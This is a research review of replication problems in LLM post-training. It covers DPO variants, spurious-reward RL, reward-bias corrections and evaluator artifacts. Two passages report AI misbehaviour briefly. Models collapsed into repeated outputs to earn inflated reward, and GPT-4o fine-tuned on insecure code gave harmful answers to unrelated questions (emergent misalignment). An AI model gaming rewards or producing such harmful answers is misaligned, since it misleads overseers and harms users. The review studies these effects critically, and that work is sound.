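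Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO and seven related methods over similar ranges, usually with at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. One of these methods, ORPO, originally had no β and trained the model in a single stage to imitate preferred answers and rank them above rejected ones. In that form, it gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. When the researchers moved the imitation into a separate, earlier stage, ORPO reached 24.1%. In their main experiments, adding and tuning a β improved ORPO by another 3.5 points and a similar method, ASFT, by 8.3 points. Gains of that size could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better algorithm.

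After this tuning, the clearest remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses raise or lower each score separately. The table gives the range across the four methods of each kind.

| Test and model | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | 19.0–21.5 | 13.5–17.3 |
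| Six mathematics tests, Qwen 7B | 28.9–30.2 | 28.4–29.4 |
| Six mathematics tests, Qwen 14B | 31.5–32.8 | 30.8–31.0 |

Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. On every measure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise–pointwise split gave the largest gap of the 70, which would happen by chance one time in 70 (p = 0.014). This p-value assumes that the researchers did not choose the grouping to fit the results. A lucky grouping is unlikely, though, because the same separation appeared with Mistral 7B and in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, where a program checked the answers.

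Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that equal tuning removes the newer methods' advantages. This fits the mathematics results, where DPO had the highest average at both model sizes. It is slightly too strong for Arena-Hard, where SimPO scored 21.5 and ORPO 20.9 against DPO's 19.0, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides by length and drops the comparison with the starting model, had the best Arena-Hard score but the lowest mathematics average of the four pairwise methods at both sizes. SimPO may suit conversation better than mathematics, but the same pattern would appear if the Arena-Hard judge favored SimPO's responses.

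The advantage of pairwise losses may be real but limited to some settings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the two kinds of loss were hard to tell apart on general instructions. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss does well, so the waste should matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They support this with a toy experiment on tiny networks. However, a ceiling effect explains the Reddit result just as well, because win rates above 90% leave little room for differences.

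### Twenty variants and five seeds

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) contains the largest test of changes to DPO's loss. The full study has about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, all in the same software and with the same data wherever the methods allowed it. To compare losses, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, using five seeds for each, and tested the results on GSM8K, where a program checks the final number.

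Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO had the best average at 53.9%, and SimPO had the worst at 38.2%.

Testing 19 alternatives against DPO requires a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, which would give a 62% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard. SimPO was significantly worse, and the other differences were inconclusive.

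Li goes further than the data support in advising practitioners to use plain DPO and calling the returns to new loss functions negligible. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, which would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. An uncorrected 95% interval for the lead, calculated from the reported spreads, runs from about 1 to 7 points. The correction for multiple comparisons guards against declaring a false winner, but a lead that isn't significant after correction doesn't mean that the two methods are equal.

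Five seeds were also too few to give the 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference that Li states. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If both methods vary that much, five seeds each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.6 points at the usual threshold, or about 8 points after the correction. Detecting a 2-point improvement after the correction would take roughly 40 seeds per method. A fairer reading is that none of the variants was dramatically better than DPO on this task with Li's settings.

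Those settings may have been unfair to SimPO. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|preferred|) log π(preferred) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. Dividing the margin by β gives the required lead in average log-probability per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a ratio of 0.5 for their 8-billion-parameter Llama, following the recommendation of SimPO's inventors. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, a ratio of 5, which asks for each token of the preferred answer to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as a token of the rejected one. Hardly any pair of sensible answers can meet that target. Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults and doubts that tuning would change the overall conclusion, but the one significant result in the comparison may come from this choice.

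Li also found a bug that matters beyond this study. The component that orders the training data uses seed 0 by default, and Li's code had not passed on the chosen seed. Three DPO runs meant to use different seeds therefore trained the same model, and their identical scores of 51.18% looked like perfect stability. With the bug fixed, DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The test of 20 variants may have had a related problem. Li reports that 12 of them ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their test scores.

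### Model size and the scoring rule

Li's most striking result is that SimPO ranked worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters but best at 7 billion. The official scores use a strict rule that counts an answer only if it has the expected format. Li also reports scores under a flexible rule that accepts other formats. The table shows both for SimPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which just imitates correct solutions. All these figures come from the runs before the bug fix.

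| GSM8K accuracy: strict, flexible | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7, 55.6 | 18.0, 44.3 | 76.4, 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2, 49.8 | 16.5, 42.9 | 83.9, 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4, 43.1 | 6.9, 40.6 | 85.8, 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO trails DPO at every size. At 7 billion parameters, it drops from first to fourth of the five methods, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. The scoring rule therefore accounts for much of the reversal, even though the evaluator is a simple program that doesn't judge writing style. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal.

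Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. DPO raised the strict score by about 6 points and lowered the flexible score by 20, so whether training appears to have helped depends on the rule.

The flexible rule also makes mistakes. SimPO's 7-billion-parameter model scored almost 5 points lower under it than under the strict rule, even though a looser rule should accept every answer that a strict one does. The flexible rule must sometimes have extracted the wrong number, perhaps because the model kept writing after it had answered. Reliable formatting also matters if another program has to read the answers. But finding out which method teaches better arithmetic would require reading a sample of the answers on which the two rules disagree.

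Chance also affects the 7-billion-parameter results, because Li did not repeat those runs after fixing the bug and each method's score is effectively from a single run. SimPO led DPO by 2.0 points under strict scoring, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points from the 1,319 test questions alone. The larger models also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it gave similar results to full training when Li compared them at 3 billion parameters.

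The gap between methods also depended heavily on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on the harder MATH problems. A score on 5,000 MATH problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the whole spread, so the order of the five on MATH is close to random. Li nevertheless describes that ranking as another inversion, with SimPO rising from fifth to second.

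The small spread on MATH suggests that the methods' effects were narrow, but not that the GSM8K differences were artifacts. Li trained the models only on GSM8K problems. On three tests of general reasoning, no trained model's average differed from the starting model's by more than 0.3 points. If the training hardly affected MATH scores either, no method could have shown an advantage there. A better test would use new school-level word problems written in a different format. If the ranking held, the methods would really differ in how well they teach that kind of arithmetic.

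### The same method on different tasks

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They used 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and two kinds of data, Reddit posts to summarise and conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness. After consulting the algorithms' inventors, they chose three settings to tune for each algorithm and tried three values of each setting. They then had a larger Gemma model compare answers to 200 prompts from each algorithm's best version with those from the model before reinforcement learning.

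Spangher and colleagues list IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, among the consistently top-performing algorithms. It won 69% of comparisons on the Reddit task, but only 51% on helpfulness and harmlessness. That drop of 18 points is nearly four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation even though it stands out among many algorithms. DPO won 69% on both. IPO's lead over DPO varies just as much across the three studies:

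| Comparison | IPO minus DPO |
|---|---|
| Li, GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | +3.2 |
| Li, GSM8K, 7 billion parameters | −2.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Arena-Hard, 8 billion | +0.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics, 14 billion | −0.5 |
| Spangher and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0 |
| Spangher and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | −18 |

The figures mix accuracy with win rates, and Spangher's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so only the signs are roughly comparable. The figures do not support a general advantage for IPO, though a paper that tested IPO only on GSM8K with the smaller model could have honestly reported such an advantage.

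The judge makes small differences in Spangher's ranking almost meaningless. Spangher and colleagues estimate that it is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are equally likely in either direction, a true win rate p shows up as

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

A real difference of 10 points between two algorithms can appear as 4 points. With 200 prompts per algorithm, the standard error of the difference is almost 5 points, and there are more than 100 pairs of algorithms to compare. The leading group is probably better than the trailing one, but the order within each group could easily change.

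The formula also implies that no measured win rate should exceed 70%, but GRPO scored 75% on the Reddit task. The excess could be chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors. Other possible explanations are that the judge is more accurate when one answer is clearly better, or that its mistakes favour models trained with reinforcement learning. Such a bias would inflate every algorithm's win rate, and more training runs would not reveal it.

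Spangher and colleagues warn that models sometimes collapsed during training into repeating the same output and received artificially high rewards for it. A sweep that selects runs by reward alone will tend to pick these. Their first filter combined the reward with a measure of word overlap between the model's summary and a human one, which should catch the worst of these runs.

### Training on random rewards

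Negative controls can test both a judge and a training setup. In training for mathematical reasoning, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this reward with a coin toss. Any gain from the random reward can't come from information about which answers are correct.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, started at 49.4%.

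| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

A new reward that gained 20 points in this setup would have done no better than a random reward, though a researcher might reasonably conclude that it worked. Shao and colleagues found that random and other spurious rewards mostly failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. They also tested two published training methods that use little or no labelled data, and both worked well on Qwen models but often brought no gain on other models.

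On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, the correct reward clearly outperformed the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The large gains therefore depended on the benchmark as well as the model.

Researchers still disagree about how a random reward can help at all. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so random rewards raise probabilities as often as they lower them, and the changes should cancel out on average. Shao's team point to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a 50% probability can rise to 60%, but one with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour whatever the model already tends to do.

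In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit was writing Python code while solving a problem, without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. If accuracy had stayed the same within each group, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% would have added 11.5. The increase in code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards, unless accuracy within the groups also improved.

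Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute Qwen's gains from spurious rewards to leaked test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, but it completed none of the questions on a newer benchmark. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only the correct reward gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

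Part of the gain may not come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original experiment, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without training, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat methods that need no training, such as adding worked examples to the prompt. A badly measured baseline makes every method look good, and it favours whichever method happens to adapt the model to the test's format.

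Leaked questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, since Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also obtained gains with Llama and QwQ models. They show mathematically that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful signal. They argue that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, and on those it almost never wrote code before or after training.

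Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems to test checkpoints saved at different points in the original training of one OLMo 2 model. Two of the checkpoints were only 5 billion training tokens apart. The earlier one came from the end of general training on mostly web text, and the later one from just after a switch to more specialised data. Mao and colleagues trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Chen's explanation can't account for that difference, because both checkpoints learned from the same wrong answers. The model family doesn't predict the result either, because the gain depends on when the checkpoint was saved.

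The same experiment shows why one good seed is weak evidence. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Nearly all of that average came from the best run, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Reporting only the best run would therefore have greatly overstated the typical gain, and a single run would almost certainly have shown little or no gain.

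*Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Researchers can compare methods without settling it, because a random-reward run in the same setup shows how much of a gain doesn't depend on the reward's content. The equivalent for DPO would be to swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. If the score still rises, the preferences did not cause that part of the gain.

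### One evaluator in every cell

Suppose a method adds 100 tokens to every answer without improving it, and the judge over-rewards length by 4 points per 100 tokens. If a researcher tests the method on four datasets and three model sizes, with five seeds for each combination, all 60 results will show a gain of about 4 points. The average gain will have a small margin of error and remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. It will look like a well-replicated fix because the same biased judge scores every run.

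A grid of ablations can only expose an artifact whose effect varies along one of its axes. It exposed random rewards because their effect depended on the model and the benchmark. A bias towards long answers could easily go undetected, since most language models can write more.

Ablations therefore need to vary the evaluator too. This takes little extra work, because a second judge or scoring rule can grade the saved answers without any new training. In Li's comparison of model sizes, using flexible scores changed the winner. The test of 20 variants reports only one score for each, so ORPO's 4-point lead might reflect better arithmetic or better formatting. Spangher and colleagues report results from two evaluators, but both are Gemma models and could share a bias.

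Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments are a stronger check because they replace the LLM judge with a program. They also change the task, the training data and the model family. The advantage of pairwise losses survived all of these changes, which is good evidence that it is real. SimPO's lead on Arena-Hard did not carry over to the mathematics experiments, but because so much changed at once, we can't tell whether the LLM judge was responsible for that lead. Grading the original Arena-Hard answers with several different judges, and having people grade a sample of them, would help us find out.

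## Replications with simple baselines: how often conclusions were reversed

A method can win on every dataset, model size and seed because its competitor was weak each time. Several research groups have repeated such comparisons with a stronger or simpler competitor, or with a different evaluator. Some of the original conclusions survived and some did not. Strictly, a reversal is a later comparison in which a published method's reported advantage disappears or becomes a disadvantage. Losing to a simple baseline is not a reversal if nobody had shown the method to be better.

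### Baselines that were too weak

By early 2024, many open models had gone through supervised training on answers from a "teacher" model, then preference training on labels from a "critic" model. The preference step raised scores substantially. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, pointed out that the teacher was often GPT-3.5 while the critic was the stronger GPT-4, so the supervised baseline had not been trained on the stronger model's answers.

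"A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models" compares two recipes on the same prompts. The AI-feedback recipe used 10% of the prompts for supervised training and the rest for DPO. The simple recipe used only supervised training, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the supervised stage, AI feedback raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than 10 points for every base model except Llama 7B. But the simple recipe matched or beat the AI-feedback recipe for every base model. The result was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

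GPT-4 also judged the results, using the same instructions it had used as critic. That should favour models trained on its preferences, which makes their failure to win more striking. But *Preference Leakage* found that judges also favour models trained on the judge's own outputs, which would help the simple recipe. In the cleanest comparison, both recipes used GPT-4's answers, and the feedback step added little or nothing.

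Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason, using a toy problem with 100 possible answers ranked by reward. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training multiplies the student's existing probabilities by exp(r/β), so it can only promote answers the student already writes fairly often. Copying the teacher gets the student to the 80th percentile directly. If the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher, preference training could do better than copying.

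A second experiment fits this explanation less well. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on preferences between its own answers, and only 47.6% after training on preferences between answers from Mistral 7B, a better model. Mistral lost little by learning from Llama's answers (68.5%, against 71.1% with its own). The base model seems to have mattered more than the quality of the sampled answers. Sharma's team also warn against extending their result to human feedback. People who have to write thousands of answers may write worse ones than they would choose from a list, so a model could learn something from their preferences that it wouldn't learn from their demonstrations.

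A baseline can also be weak because it is unfamiliar with the task being tested. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) examined models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematical reasoning. According to the scores in the original papers, these models beat the base model by 27.07 points on average. Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the base, a short round of reinforcement learning before testing it. They first trained each model on a single question whose answer they supplied. Each model then answered the benchmark's questions several times and was rewarded for agreeing with its most common answer, so this second stage didn't use the correct answers.

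After this preparation, the average gap almost vanished, and the base model outperformed several of the trained ones. Results were similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter version and for some Llama models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead, so the procedure doesn't simply erase all differences.

Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of MATH-500 and testing on the other half, and the two scores were nearly equal. But that check can't rule out leaked questions, because if the base model had already seen MATH-500, as its ability to complete the problems from memory suggests, both halves would have leaked. The preparation may then have made stored answers easier to retrieve. "Familiarity" may also cover more than learning a format, since the same kind of majority-vote reward raised this base model's MATH-500 score by 27.1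 points in Shao's experiments, a large gain to attribute to format alone. So the result is good evidence against the claim that these training methods taught new reasoning ability, but not against the more modest claim that the trained models work better as released, since most users will not run reinforcement learning on their questions first.

Missing baselines have also been a problem in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Many of these features seem to match recognisable concepts, so the autoencoder might help with probing, which means training a small classifier to read some property from the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this against logistic regression and four other standard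 methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets.

Their design avoids choosing methods by their test scores. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and reported its score on separate test data, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without these probes. Adding a candidate can lower the test score because it sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

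Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse-autoencoder features to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test prompts unlike the training prompts. In all four conditions, sparse-autoencoder probes did worse on average than logistic regression. Few earlier papers had shown any practical advantage for these probes, so this did not reverse an established result. Some papers had suggested an advantage in finding faulty datasets and detecting properties spread over several tokens. The team also saw promising results on these tasks at first, but then got similar results with better-designed ordinary baselines.

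### Hallucination detectors under a different evaluator

Some conclusions can be reversed without adding a new method to the comparison. A hallucination detector is meant to flag false answers, for example by measuring how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are false. Many papers decided this with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too little wording with a reference answer.

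This scoring works badly when answers differ in length. If the reference is the single word "Paris" and a model gives it in a correct 12-word sentence, precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the combined score is about 0.15. The usual threshold is 0.3, so the correct sentence counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer longer than five words fails, so a detector that responds only to length would appear to perform fairly well.

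*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-scored six detectors with GPT-4o-mini as the judge of correctness. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random false answer a higher score than a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Across two language models and three datasets, 28 of the 36 scores fell. The largest drop was from 0.852 to 0.584, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides the drop by the new score. The drop is only 31% of the old score, but it removed 76% of the detector's lead over chance.

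The detectors' scores fell, and their ranking also changed. This table shows Eigenscore's lead over semantic entropy in AUROC, averaged over the three datasets. Eigenscore analyses a model's internal states, while semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are.

| Eigenscore minus semantic entropy | Correctness by ROUGE | Correctness by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
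| Llama, no examples in the prompt | +0.012 | −0.074 |
| Llama, five examples | +0.019 | −0.026 |
| Mistral, no examples | +0.035 | −0.056 |
| Mistral, five examples | +0.010 | −0.038 |

The sign changes in all four rows. Semantic entropy also held up best, ranking first under the judge for both models when the prompt had no examples.

Changing the evaluator reveals an artifact only if the new evaluator is better. Three people labelled 200 answers for the paper, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers, but the judge is almost certainly closer to human judgement.

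*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that simple heuristics, such as the average length of an answer and how much the length varies, often match or beat more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy. Length may be partly a real signal, because a model may well ramble when it can't answer correctly.

### The 1,000 longest answers

A simple baseline can itself win because of an evaluator artifact. The length-only reward that matched a learned reward model raised this suspicion, as does a well-known result about choosing training data. Two earlier projects had argued that a small, high-quality set of examples is enough for supervised training. LIMA used 1,000 examples that people selected or wrote by hand. AlpaGasus kept the examples that GPT-3.5 rated most highly in a larger dataset, Alpaca. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) simply used the 1,000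 Alpaca examples with the longest answers.

With Llama 2 7B as the base model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the LIMA-trained model in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA-trained model in 28.3%; the rest were ties. Results on other tests were less clear. In the table, AlpaGasus means the 1,000 top-rated examples, to match the size of the other two sets.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: longest, LIMA, AlpaGasus | MT-Bench: longest, LIMA, AlpaGasus |
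|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.16, 2.74, 2.69 | 3.96, 3.95, 3.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.13, 6.76, 4.91 | 5.80, 6.18, 6.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.80, 5.64, 4.87 | 5.32, 5.18, 4.70 |

The longest examples beat LIMA in four of the six cells and AlpaGasus in four. Many of the gaps are tiny. A 3% win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 0.6 points, so the order in the first AlpacaEval cell could easily be due to chance. LIMA also stayed ahead in direct comparisons on the 13-billion-parameter model.

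Zhao and colleagues tested for length bias in several ways. PaLM 2, as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4. In the direct comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter model, the LIMA-trained model's answers were about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples, so length can't explain that result. The two Alpaca-based rivals gave much shorter answers, so the team used prompts to make the lengths similar, for instance 184 tokens against 197, and both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. They also collected 425 human preferences, with instructions to ignore length, and that model won 71.0%. However, the human study compared it only with the model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, not with LIMA or AlpaGasus.

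On a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks with known answers, LIMA training raised the base model's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while training on the longest examples and training on AlpaGasus each added about 1 point. So length bias seems a poor explanation for the simple baseline's success with judges, but some other preference of the judges could still have contributed.

In an improved version of the baseline, GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 long answers. This version won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA and lost 20.2%, averaged over the three base models. The rewriting instructions suggested adding detail and bullet points, which judges are known to like, but the version also scored 56.4% on the tests with known answers, slightly above LIMA. With the rewriting step, it is no longer a very simple baseline. It is fair to conclude that picking long examples did about as well as more laborious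 curation, which weakens the case for the laborious methods but does not show that curation was worthless.

### Poor labels and narrow tests

Prompting provides the most lopsided result of all. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering a model to bring a given concept into its answers, for 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder does this by strengthening the feature whose label matches the concept. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

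score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method that inserts the concept but makes the English unreadable scores zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA fine-tuning 0.615 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Even a simple difference of averages, the mean activation on text with the concept minus the mean on text without it, gave a direction that scored higher than sparse autoencoders, at 0.239.

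Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which a language model had written and which often described particular words rather than broader ideas. Strengthening a mislabelled feature will produce the wrong concept, however well the method works. But better selection did not improve steering at first. When the team used labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 AUROC, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

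*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offered a partial rebuttal in May 2026. It measured how often each feature was active in posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and labelled the feature with the tag whose posts it picked out most reliably. After filtering for features likely to affect the output, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches per site. Steering with those features scored about as well on several sites as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still below prompting.

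This recovery is real but smaller than it sounds. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Steering towards the best 50 matches is also easier than steering towards a random sample of the method's labelled features. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with the old labels, their scores were about as low as those Wu's team had reported. Both results can therefore be right, since most automatically labelled features steer badly but some carefully chosen ones steer fairly well.

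The two sides also disagree about whether prompting is a fair baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers trained the model to follow prompts. This isn't a problem for someone who wants to control a model, because every user benefits from that training. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether features cause the behaviour their labels describe.

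Narrow test data can inflate a finding as well as a method. In the original work on emergent misalignment, training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts. Of the 12 open models they tested, two showed the effect with both random seeds and three with only one of the two. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o, so the original claim replicated, but the results are poor support for any claim about language models in general.

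### Chance and failed runs

Chance is probably the most common reason a small lead disappears, but few papers document a case, because a lead that was due to chance is a dull finding. Li's test of 20 versions of DPO comes closest to doing so. No alternative clearly beat the original, although the test could detect only large differences.

A re-implementation can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the method. ODIN, the reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, did better than ordinary training in its original paper when answers had the same length. Lamparth and colleagues describe two later attempts that found no benefit. In the attempt by Bu's team, the ODIN model won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected model and lost 31%, but its answers averaged 206 tokens and the uncorrected model's averaged 261, so the test was not at equal length. In the attempt by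 Kim's team, ODIN had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, against 19.0% for the uncorrected model. But the model had scored 17.0% before reinforcement learning, so training with ODIN made it worse, and the apparent reversal may just mean that the run failed.

The same difficulty affects papers that copy baseline scores from earlier work, since beating a score that nobody can reproduce shows little. The paper introducing LMPO, a 2025 variant of DPO, reported gains over figures taken from the SimPO paper, although it also reported a failure to reproduce SimPO's own results.

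### Thirty papers on reward bias

The nearest thing to a systematic count is a survey by Lamparth and colleagues of 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. None of the 30 reported all the measurements of quality and off-target features on the team's checklist. In five, quality fell in at least one setting:

| Correction | Where quality fell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training pairs, Singhal's team | One of two datasets with a reported result | 44% win rate, simulated annotators |
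| Balanced training pairs, re-run by Bu's team | The one dataset tested | 25% wins and 45% losses, GPT-4o |
| Length-regularised DPO, Park's team | Summaries, at one value of β | Win rate from about 56% to about 45%, GPT-4 |
| Local regression, Huang's team | Two of five reward models | Lamparth's re-test |
| Linear probe, Fein's team | One of five reward models | Lamparth's re-test |

Five papers out of 30 is 17%, but the five cover only four corrections, because balanced pairs appear twice. Bu's team ran balanced pairs as a baseline, and their own method won 37% of comparisons against uncorrected training and lost 28%. The last two papers reported favourable results, and their corrections failed only when Lamparth's team re-tested them.

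Lamparth's team call the quantity that fell "true reward", but in all five rows the evidence comes from a language model's verdicts. In Bu's experiment, balanced pairs shortened answers to 125 tokens, from 198 before reinforcement learning, and length-regularised DPO shortens answers by design. A judge biased toward longer answers would mark both down even if the answers were no worse. Lamparth's team acknowledge this for Park's result, which also comes from single training runs. They estimate that the drop is statistically significant, though Park's team had said it was not. A failure in this table can therefore be an evaluator artifact, just as a success can. The GSM8K result from the re-test, which is not in the table, is the firmest evidence because a program checked the answers. Local regression lowered one reward model's score there by 3.6 points.

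The conclusions of the remaining 25 papers have not been reversed. Twelve of these papers found that quality improved but did not measure enough off-target features to rule out a side effect. The other 13 did not isolate, or did not measure, the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. The label "not certified" refers to these omissions. A reversal requires a new measurement that contradicts the old one, and nobody has made a new measurement for most of these papers. The standard dates from 2026, and 18 of the 30 papers are older.

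Some uncertified results are quite convincing. A 2023 method by Shen and colleagues trains a small extra model alongside the reward model to capture the part of the reward that comes from length, then discards the extra model. The resulting language model beat one trained the ordinary way in 57.5% of comparisons judged by people, 61.4% by simulated annotators and 59.6% by GPT-4. Its answers were shorter in all six configurations, so a bias towards length would have worked against it. The method remains uncertified because nobody measured whether the model became overconfident, but the evidence for it is too good to class it as a failure.

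### Why nobody can state a field-wide rate

The table sorts the six comparisons of methods by their most likely cause.

| Comparison | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback and supervised training | Reversed | Weak baseline |
| Reasoning training and the base model | Reversed for most models; the distilled one kept its lead | Weak baseline |
| Sparse-autoencoder probes and logistic regression | No general advantage to reverse; some suggested uses did not hold up | Weak baseline |
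| Eigenscore and semantic entropy | Reversed | Evaluator artifact |
| Curated and longest examples | Mixed | Narrow tests, with some chance |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering and prompting | No earlier lead to reverse; partial recovery later | Poor labels |

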